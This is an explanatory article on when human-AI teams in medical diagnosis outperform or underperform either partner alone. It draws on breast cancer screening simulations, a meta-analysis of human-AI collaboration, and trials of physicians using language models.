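# Why human-AI teams can do worse than one partner alone, and when an AI should hand a diagnosis to a clinician

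## What counts as a team doing worse, and how do AI and clinicians share cases?

In research on medical diagnosis, a human-AI team is a clinician and an AI system that work on the same set of cases and produce one answer for each. The AI may advise the clinician, vote alongside the clinician, or decide some cases by itself. Hundreds of experiments have compared such teams with each member working alone, and the team often scores lower than one of the two. Much of the evidence on clinical workflows comes from breast cancer screening, where some programmes already use AI to sort real cases and later diagnoses show which decisions were right.

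A screening programme can use an AI to reduce the number of mammograms (breast X-rays) that radiologists read. The AI gives each examination a score that rises with the estimated risk of cancer. If the score is at or below a chosen cut-off, the AI clears the examination as normal and no radiologist looks at it. If the score is above the cut-off, a radiologist reads the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this arrangement on 114,229 past examinations from a single US centre, using scores from an open-source model called Mirai. Of these examinations, 864 were followed by a confirmed cancer diagnosis within twelve months. With the cut-off at 0.20, the AI cleared 85,220 examinations, about three-quarters of the total, including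 223 of the 864 with cancer. Radiologists reading without the filter had caught 141 of those 223 cancers and missed the other 82.

This team lost 141 cancers but spared radiologists 85,220 readings, so whether it did worse depends on the measure and on what the team is compared with.

### Three comparisons

The comparison needs three scores on the same cases: the human alone, the AI alone and the team. A team can score below the human alone. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, for example, a researcher described radiologists who were less accurate with AI than without it in cases where the AI was uncertain. A team can also score below the better-partner baseline, which is the higher of the two solo scores, or below both partners. Many teams score below the better partner but well above the weaker one.

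Success also comes in two grades, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, named separately. Augmentation means that the team outperforms the human alone, whether or not it outperforms the AI. Synergy means that the team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Many papers call synergy complementarity, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as an inequality:

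L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) )

Here L is the error on a set of cases with known answers. The inequality is strict, so a team that only matches its better member has not achieved complementarity.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before answering were right 69% of the time. This was augmentation, because the team did 14 points better than people alone, but not synergy, because it did 4 points worse than the AI alone. If accuracy were the only concern, it would make sense to let the AI do the job alone. The team would have been worse than both only if it had scored below 55%. When the same experimenters used photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and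 the team scored 90%, which is synergy.

Popular accounts often blur these distinctions, and so do some scholarly ones, partly because of the word "either". Vaccaro and colleagues found that the average team across 106 experiments beat the human alone but fell short of the better partner. Yet their discussion describes teams as performing "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", which many readers will take to mean worse than both. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on experiments with generative AI, uses similar wording one sentence after reporting that teams outperformed humans. Euronews (2024) made a different mistake, reporting that teams did not exceed AI systems working alone. The AI alone is the right comparison only in experiments where it was the better partner. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), accurately used the phrase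 "the best of humans or AI alone".

### The basic test statistics

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a coarse measure for screening because nearly everyone screened is healthy. Diagnostic studies therefore measure accuracy separately for diseased and healthy cases. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or an AI correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. In the data that Bernstein and colleagues used, radiologists working without AI recalled 716 of the 864 examinations with cancer, a sensitivity of 83%. They cleared 104,189 of the 113,365 examinations without cancer, a specificity of 92%, and the remaining 9,176 were false alarms.

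A sensitivity figure also depends on how long researchers follow patients to find missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues counted diagnoses within one year. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, used 39 months of follow-up and found that the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. Longer follow-up can lower measured sensitivity because it includes cancers that may have been invisible or not yet present at the examination. The two programmes also differ in other ways, so these figures don't establish that British readers are half as good as American ones.

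Prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease, was 0.76% in the whole American caseload. With the AI filter's cut-off at 0.20, it was 0.26% among the cases the AI cleared and 2.2% among those it passed on. A radiologist reading only the cases passed on would see cancer about three times as often as before, although roughly 98 of every 100 cases would still be healthy.

The cut-off, or threshold, turns a score into an action. In an AI filter it is also the handover point, the score at which a case passes from the AI to a clinician. Moving it changes sensitivity and specificity even though the AI stays the same. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the share of cancers Mirai flagged from 74% to 94%, but reduced the share of healthy cases it cleared from 75% to 36%. Bernstein and colleagues looked at 0.20 because the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest there. Maximizing that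 sum is one of several ways to calculate a handover point.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated system, cases scored 10% turn out positive 10% of the time. If Mirai's scores had been calibrated for these women, more than 20% of the examinations scored above 0.20 would have had cancer, but only 2.2% did. A score of 0.20 from this system therefore shouldn't be read as a one-in-five chance of cancer. The scores still ranked cases usefully, since cancer was about eight times as common above the cut-off as below it.

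### Who decides, and where a case changes hands

The "human alone" in these comparisons can be one clinician or a small team. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists in Germany read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide on recall. Many European programmes use some form of double reading, while American programmes typically rely on one reader.

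*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies covering about a million examinations and sorted them by the job the AI did. The least disruptive job is assisted reading. The AI marks suspicious areas and may show a score, but the radiologist makes the final decision on every case, so there is no handover. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which this kind of help raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time hardly changed (146 and 149 seconds), so the AI saved no labour.

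The AI can also replace one of the two independent readers. If it disagrees with the radiologist, the case goes to a second radiologist or a consensus meeting. If both read the case as negative, it closes after only one human has looked at it. A few studies dropped the arbitration step and counted any positive reading as a recall. In a simulation from Munich, that rule raised the recall rate from 13.4% to as much as 25.5% and found no more cancers than double reading.

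An AI filter goes further by removing the human from part of the caseload. In the gatekeeper version, as in the opening example, the AI makes the final decision on the cases it clears and the radiologist decides the rest. The gatekeepers that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed removed between 20% and 70% of examinations. Another version, decision referral, has two handover points. In a Danish simulation that used a ten-point score, the AI cleared everything below 5, recalled everything above 9.989, and deferred the cases in between to two radiologists. Deferral means that the AI passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. The Swedish MASAI trial gave the AI a smaller role, and radiologists read every examination. One radiologist read the cases with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so the AI determined how many radiologists read each case but left the decision to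 them.

Under full automation, the AI decides every case. Researchers mostly use this as a benchmark, and the result depends on which humans they compare the AI with. In the British study, the AI had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared an AI with the full procedure of double reading with consensus conferences, and the AI alone did worse, even after the researchers gave each make of machine its own threshold.

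Sossavi and colleagues left the AI-only results out of their pooled figures because no screening service uses AI alone. That choice is reasonable, but it means the pooled figures compare teams only with human readers, so they can be used to assess augmentation but not synergy.

### One team, several verdicts

The opening example has no single answer under these terms. The table gives the results at a cut-off of 0.20, with accuracy calculated from the counts that Bernstein and colleagues published.

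| | Cancers found (of 864) | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 716 | 148 | 9,176 | 91.8% |
| AI alone, recalling every case above 0.20 | 641 | 223 | 28,368 | 75.0% |
| AI filter, then radiologist | 575 | 289 | 3,373 | 96.8% |

The team is more accurate than either member alone and raises fewer false alarms, but it also misses more cancers than either, which makes it worse on that measure in the strict sense. This can happen even if neither one's judgement gets worse. Because the AI can only clear cases, the team finds a cancer only if the AI passes the case on and the radiologist then recalls the woman. As long as the radiologist reads each case as before, the team cannot find more cancers than the weaker of the two would alone. False alarms fall so steeply because they also have to pass both steps.

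Radiologists may well read a filtered pile differently. To allow for this, Bernstein and colleagues assumed that radiologists would catch between 10% and 70% of the 66 cancers in that pile that they had originally missed. Even the highest rate adds only 46 cancers, for a total of 621, which is still fewer than either partner found alone. The row for the AI alone may not be a realistic baseline, though, because it involves recalling a quarter of all women screened, which nobody proposes. A higher cut-off would give the AI fewer false alarms but more misses, so the better-partner baseline also depends on the cut-off.

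Accuracy is the least informative column. If p is the prevalence, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

and with p at 0.0076, sensitivity carries less than 1% of the weight. A programme that cleared every examination unread would be 99.2% accurate and would find no cancer at all. An exchange rate is more honest. Compared with the radiologist alone, the filter at 0.20 avoids about 41 false alarms and 604 readings for each additional cancer missed. At 0.05 it avoids about 81 false alarms and 1,370 readings for each, but it clears only 36% of the caseload. Which of these is acceptable, if either is, depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a needless recall, and on how short of radiologists the programme is.

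Some teams have both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than either partner alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reported a retrospective German study of decision referral in which the AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, the average radiologist 87.2% and 93.4%, and the team 89.8% and 94.4%. The team therefore did better than either partner however one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. The AI in that design could recall women as well as clear them, so either the AI or a radiologist could catch a cancer.

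The formal definition of complementarity leaves out most of these considerations. Ferrario and colleagues object that it is a yes-or-no test of relative accuracy that ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort spent on it. A team can pass even if its errors fall more heavily on one group of patients. Two poor performers can also pass if they are more accurate together than either is alone.

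Whether a team counts as doing worse can depend on its workload as much as on its errors. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI on the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen and compared 17 ways of using it with routine double reading. When the AI served as an extra reader and the cases it flagged went to additional human review, it led to 11 more cancer diagnoses, a rise of 10.4%, but also to 11.3% more recalls and 6% more reading. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI whenever it agreed with the first would have cut reading by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but would have missed one cancer that double reading caught. The researchers preferred to use the AI as an extra reader and have it replace the second radiologist only when both it and the first radiologist judged a case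 negative. This design kept the 11 extra cancer diagnoses, left recalls level and reduced reading by 31%, assuming one radiologist settles each disputed case. If three radiologists do so, the reduction in reading is 19%.

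## How often do human-AI teams fall short of the better partner?

Human-AI teams do worse than the better partner alone slightly more often than not. In the main meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate experiments), Vaccaro and colleagues examined 315 comparisons from decision tasks scored by accuracy. The team did worse than the better partner in 175 of them (56%) and better in the other 140. The average loss was small, but it combines large losses with large gains. Whether a team loses or gains depends mostly on whether the human or the AI performs better alone.

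### What the meta-analysis counted

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases covering computer science, information systems and the social sciences. They looked for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 whose abstracts mentioned people, AI, some kind of help or collaboration, and an experiment. A paper qualified if it was in English, described an original experiment, and gave numerical scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, with enough detail to calculate an effect size. They excluded tasks that one partner cannot attempt alone. They also excluded simulations, which rules out work like that of Bernstein and colleagues on American mammograms. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes.

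In more than 95% of these teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which in clinical terms is assisted reading. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about assisted reading, but it tells us almost nothing about AI filters that clear cases without a clinician seeing them.

The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in units of the spread between participants:

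g = J × (team mean − baseline mean) / standard deviation

J is a correction factor just below 1 that matters only in small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different measures, such as percentage accuracy and a quality grade out of seven, on one scale. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of +0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points and a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because g treats all measures alike, a clinician can't use g alone to work out how many cancers a team would miss.

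The average human-AI team did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the human alone (g = +0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). It therefore achieved augmentation but not synergy. The estimate also favored the team over the AI alone (g = +0.30), but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.62, so the average team may have been no better than the AI.

Teams that did worse than both partners were much rarer. Against the weaker partner the pooled effect was +1.14, which means the average team cleared that bar easily. The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how many teams did not. In the 315 accuracy comparisons, 150 teams scored below the AI and 175 below the better partner. Ignoring ties,

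below both = below human + below AI − below better partner = below human − 25

If the effects against the human alone follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Vaccaro and colleagues report, about 16% of the 315 teams, or roughly 50, scored below the human. That leaves roughly 25 teams, or 8%, below both partners. The bell curve is an assumption, and the true share could easily be half or double that, but even double would be well below 56%.

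### Where teams gained and where they lost

The researchers then checked whether features of the experiments were associated with better or worse results. The table gives the average g for the main features.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against better partner | Team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
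| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | +0.66 |
| Sub-tasks assigned in advance | 4 | +0.22 | +0.16 |

The relative strength of the partners made the most difference. When the AI was better alone, adding a person cost about half a standard deviation. When the person was better alone, adding the AI gained nearly as much. (In that row the human is the better partner, so the two columns make the same comparison. They differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

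The hotel-review and bird experiment produced both outcomes with most other things held fixed. The two tasks used the same participant pool and interface, and the AI was equally accurate on both. The team did worse than the AI on reviews, where the AI was stronger, and beat both partners on birds, where people were stronger. Teams scored 69% on reviews and 90% on birds, while averaging the two partners' scores would have given 64% and 77%, so people were doing something more selective than averaging.

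Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject. This is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis because the experiments they pooled did not separately measure how well people judged when to trust the AI. It also doesn't establish how much a team could gain if that judgement were perfect, which depends on how often both partners are wrong about the same cases.

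Task type mattered too. Teams showed a clear loss on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options or give a number, and a gain on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. MIT Sloan (2024) described this as "much potential" for creative work, which is fair, but the benefit isn't established. The interval for the 34 creation-task effect sizes runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain could be zero. There is stronger evidence that results were better for creation tasks than for decision tasks (p = 0.006). Diagnosis is mostly a decision task, so the decision-task result applies.

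On tasks that used images, the average team roughly matched the better partner (+0.07), but on tasks with a yes-or-no answer it did much worse (−0.53). Deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram involves both images and a yes-or-no answer, so for radiology the two results conflict. The estimate was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although the interval for experts included zero.

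### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Many researchers studying human-AI teams have tried to help people judge the AI by showing its reasons or its confidence. Neither made a significant difference in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on this work.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that conclusion is premature. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that participants usually had very little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback.

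The average effect relative to the better partner was +0.12 when participants received feedback and −0.17 when they did not. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right. For others, they may just make the AI more persuasive.

The idea is good, but the data supporting it are thin. The +0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. If they are right about feedback, screening is a hard setting to learn in, because a radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not find out for years.

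### Dividing the work in advance

Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback on its features, and the AI then produced the assessment. This reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their input. In another, an AI classified images and estimated how confident a person would be about each one. It kept the images on which its own confidence was higher and handed the rest to humans. The team scored 84%, compared with 67% for humans alone and 75% for the AI alone.

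The third experiment asked people to edit summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch. The average across all three experiments was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is compatible with a sizeable loss or a large gain.

The image experiment is the closest of the three to the deferral designs used in screening, and its result is encouraging. But it is only one experiment, and its participants were not clinicians looking for a rare disease. The meta-analysis can't settle whether sorting cases between an AI and a clinician works better than showing the clinician the AI's answer.

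### How much weight the average can bear

No single result accounts for the −0.23, since leaving out any one effect size, experiment or paper gave estimates between −0.28 and −0.19. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation, because journals would presumably favour studies in which teams succeed, and the standard tests showed no sign of it. Those tests did show signs of bias in the comparison with humans alone, so the +0.64 may be somewhat too high.

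Although the average is stable, results vary widely between experiments. The heterogeneity statistic, I², was 97.7%, so nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. On the published variance estimate, true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.23. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are above zero. This is consistent with the 44% of accuracy comparisons in which the team outperformed the better partner. For planning a particular workflow, this range matters much more than the narrow confidence interval around the average.

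The average also depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was the stronger partner in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Weighting the two subgroup results by their size gives about −0.21, close to the headline figure. If the comparisons were split evenly between the subgroups, the same arithmetic would give −0.04, which is almost no loss. So the headline figure reflects the mix of tasks in the literature at least as much as it reflects teamwork. A referee made a related point in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that researchers tend to choose tasks on which AI does well and that teams will then rarely beat the AI on average.

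The same referee raised the more basic objection that people keep humans involved in radiology and bail decisions because they worry about rare, serious errors, and a measure of average performance can miss the benefit of preventing them. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted this and recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are. The reliance on average performance is probably the most important limitation for diagnosis.

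The baseline may also be statistically biased, a possibility Vaccaro and colleagues did not test. Taking the higher of two measured scores tends to favour whichever partner was lucky, so the baseline comes out a little too high and the team looks a little too bad. For example, suppose the human and the AI are equally good, the AI's score is known exactly, and n people take the test. The higher score then exceeds the true value by about 0.4/√n standard deviations on average. With 50 people that is 0.06, about a quarter of the reported loss.

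But this is the worst case, because the bias almost vanishes when one partner is clearly better. Where the AI was stronger, the average team performed 0.74 standard deviations above the human and 0.54 below the AI, so the partners were well over one standard deviation apart. Chance will seldom reverse a gap that large. Where the human was stronger, the bias would make the gain of +0.46 too small. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although it could change the result of some close comparisons.

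The better-partner baseline also depends on hindsight, because experimenters pick whichever partner did better on the images tested. Some experiments used as few as 15 images. On a test that short, the measured accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time in the long run has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A hospital has to choose beforehand and will sometimes choose wrongly, so the baseline is somewhat harder to beat than the partner a hospital would choose.

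### Newer systems, and clinicians

The experiments end in June 2023, and many of the systems in them were simple. Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the effect sizes describe that literature and not necessarily work with current AI. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the experimenters used output made to look like an AI's instead of a working AI. The problem may also have been fading. The average loss was 0.59 with simpler models and 0.02 with deep learning, and the yearly estimates rose from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023.

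The trend did not carry over to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier meta-analysis. Teams again did better than humans alone, with an average effect size of +0.53, but they did worse than the better partner, with an average of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

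That second comparison rests on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come with a score for the AI alone. Researchers who test the AI alone may also study different tasks from those who don't. Another limitation is that AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions it checked, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. These checks suggest that the extracted numbers are accurate, but give less assurance that the agents found all the relevant studies.

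The follow-up supports some of the earlier patterns and weakens others. Dividing the work between human and AI was again associated with better results, and this time the association was statistically significant (p = 0.031 for synergy). Explanations, which had made no difference before, were now associated with larger gains over the human alone. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so neither result is firm.

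The most hopeful result of the 2024 meta-analysis did not clearly reappear in the newer experiments. When the human was the better partner, teams in the earlier studies comfortably outperformed the human alone, but teams in the newer experiments no longer did so by a wide margin. It would therefore be risky to assume that a clinician who outperforms an AI will gain from using it.

Meta-analyses now exist for medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed and pooled studies of clinicians working with language models, and *AutoAnalysis* used their list of studies in its own search. To show synergy, a team must outperform both unaided clinicians and the model alone on the same cases, but most experiments with generative AI leave out the model's score. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial that included it, in which GPT-4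 alone scored well above the physicians using it.

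## What happens when doctors diagnose with a language model at hand?

In most recent trials, doctors did better with a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary prose) than without one. But in several of them, the assisted doctors scored below the model alone, so they achieved augmentation but not synergy. The clearest case of a human-AI team doing worse than either partner alone comes from a study of the general public.

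### Two early trials with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, alongside their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual references. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

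The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians using GPT-4 thus scored well below GPT-4 alone, though not below physicians working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

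These percentages are scores on a grid, not shares of correct diagnoses. Each physician filled in three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A plausible candidate earned one point, and each set of findings earned up to two. More than half of the points were for findings, and only about a tenth were for the final diagnosis. Goh and colleagues sensibly wanted to measure reasoning as well as answers, but filling in every box also raises the score. A language model does that easily, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may not. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of being right, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

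The researchers may also have given GPT-4 alone an advantage. They wrote its prompt according to published advice, refined it over several rounds and ran it three times on each case. The physicians got no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never. Some of the gap between their scores and GPT-4's 92% may therefore reflect the researchers' skill at prompting. Goh and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest training clinicians to write prompts or building a ready-made prompt into hospital software. *From Tool to Teammate* examined the question using a custom version of GPT-4 and workflows in which the AI gives its opinion before or after the physician.

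Goh's group also ran a trial on management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through up to five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the assisted physicians roughly matched it. This comparison is imprecise because it uses only 25 answers from the model. The interval for the difference runs from 9 points below the model to 7 points above it.

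It's not clear why the second trial went better. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, lists the task, the information available, the scoring and the interaction as possible reasons. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 alone scored only about 7 points higher than the unassisted physicians on management, compared with 16 on diagnosis, so the assisted physicians had a smaller gap to close. Diagnosis itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the management trial included some diagnostic questions and GPT-4 raised scores on those by 12 points.

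The gain in the management trial is also less certain than it looks. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scoring also took no points off for wrong answers. In a separate rating of harm, 4.2% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those written without it were rated as having a high likelihood of harm, while ratings of severe harm were about equally common in both groups. The trial gives little reason to think GPT-4 made the physicians' plans safer or more dangerous.

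### Specialist questions and a stronger model

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested a much newer model on real questions from doctors. The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. In 61% of the cases, the reviewing specialists also added missing facts or made small changes to the original advice.

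For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, from ordering a blood test to sending the patient to an emergency department. An action could be appropriate, inappropriate or uncertain, and the raters also judged how much harm would follow from getting it wrong. An automated grader then compared each written plan with the list. The main score combines two quantities:

precision = weight of appropriate actions in the plan / weight of all listed actions in the plan

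recall = weight of appropriate actions in the plan / weight of all appropriate actions for the case

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Actions with mild, moderate and severe consequences have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one appropriate action whose omission could do severe harm, two moderate ones and four mild ones, for a total weight of 44. A plan with only the severe action and one moderate action has a recall of 32/44 and an F1 of 0.84. A plan with everything except the severe action has a recall of 20/44 and an F1 of 0.63, even though it is three times as long. Weighted F1 is a better measure for clinical purposes than a count of correct answers, because it penalizes bad advice and reflects the severity of each mistake.

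The April 2026 trial included 101 fully qualified generalist physicians, mostly from internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions. In the first, they could search the internet and use medical references but no AI. In the second, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, the model that did best on these cases at the time. In the third, they could use any tool they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out.

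Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but the gain was modest and they still scored below leading models working alone. This comparison is fairer than the one in the 2024 trial because the physicians and the models received nearly identical instructions. *RareLens* (2026), a study of a model for rare diseases, similarly found that assisted physicians improved substantially but scored below the model alone.

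Many physicians barely used the assistant. The logged conversations come from only 72 of the 101 physicians and average 1.8 exchanges per case. Physicians who sent more messages did not score higher. Those who used AI outscored those who didn't, and this gap was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions. But physicians chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been more careful doctors, or may have turned to it on different kinds of cases.

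In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also included appropriate actions that the model had not mentioned. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in the same conversations.

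This is probably the most encouraging result in the study, but it doesn't quite establish synergy. The calculation uses GPT-5.4 as these physicians questioned it, and a model with the researchers' full instructions might set a higher baseline. Adding suggestions to a plan can also raise recall but not lower it, and the scoring rewards higher recall heavily when the suggestions matter. Bad advice lowers precision, but the raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so an expensive and tiresome list of harmless tests could still score well.

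Some of the physicians' shortfall may come from not writing down everything they intended to do. The grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor who orders an antibiotic may assume that someone will tell the patient when to come back, and lose points for not writing it down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

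A higher score also doesn't make the models safe to use without supervision. Across the 20 language models and four specialized medical tools in the main analysis, following the advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a supervising doctor to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

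### Certified software that saved time

In September 2026 several outlets reported that certified diagnostic software had made doctors faster but no more accurate in ALLIANCE, a trial that Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues published as a preprint on medRxiv. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that the European Union has certified for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three rheumatology cases. Those with the software averaged 94 seconds per case and named the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 206 seconds and 35.0% for those without it.

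Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% when physicians consulted the software, and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the group that consulted conventional sources. The headline is easy to misread because the software did help, but only about as much as conventional sources, though in less than half the time. The researchers had planned this comparison, since the trial's registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, compares the software with conventional decision support.

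Prof. Valmed also did poorly on its own, with 33.3% of its diagnoses right, the same as the physicians using it. More worrying, the physicians' average reported confidence rose from 39% before they consulted the software to 57% afterward, although only 33% of their diagnoses with it were right. The study used only three cases, all difficult, so one unusual case could change these figures a good deal.

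The time spent on a case may indicate when assistance helps. In the two trials where physicians with a model showed no clear gain, they were no slower than those without one, and in ALLIANCE they were much faster. In the management trial, physicians with a model did better and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Students with a language model also did better and took longer in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025). They outperformed both students with conventional resources and the model alone, which is synergy, and took 505 seconds per case compared with 287.

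Perhaps people gain from a model when they use it to think further rather than to finish sooner. Four trials with different tasks and participants can't establish that. Extra time is at most part of the explanation, since the benefit in the management trial was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time.

### Where good advice gets lost

A doctor has to ask the model a question, read its answer and decide whether to adopt it. Good advice can be lost at any of these steps, and a final score doesn't show which step failed.

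*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurements of where the losses occur, although its participants were not clinicians. The Oxford team asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, name the conditions that might explain them and choose the right kind of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

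When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. The control group, who worked without a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People using a model therefore did worse at this than both the control group and the models alone. On the choice of care, they did about as well as the control group and generally worse than the models alone.

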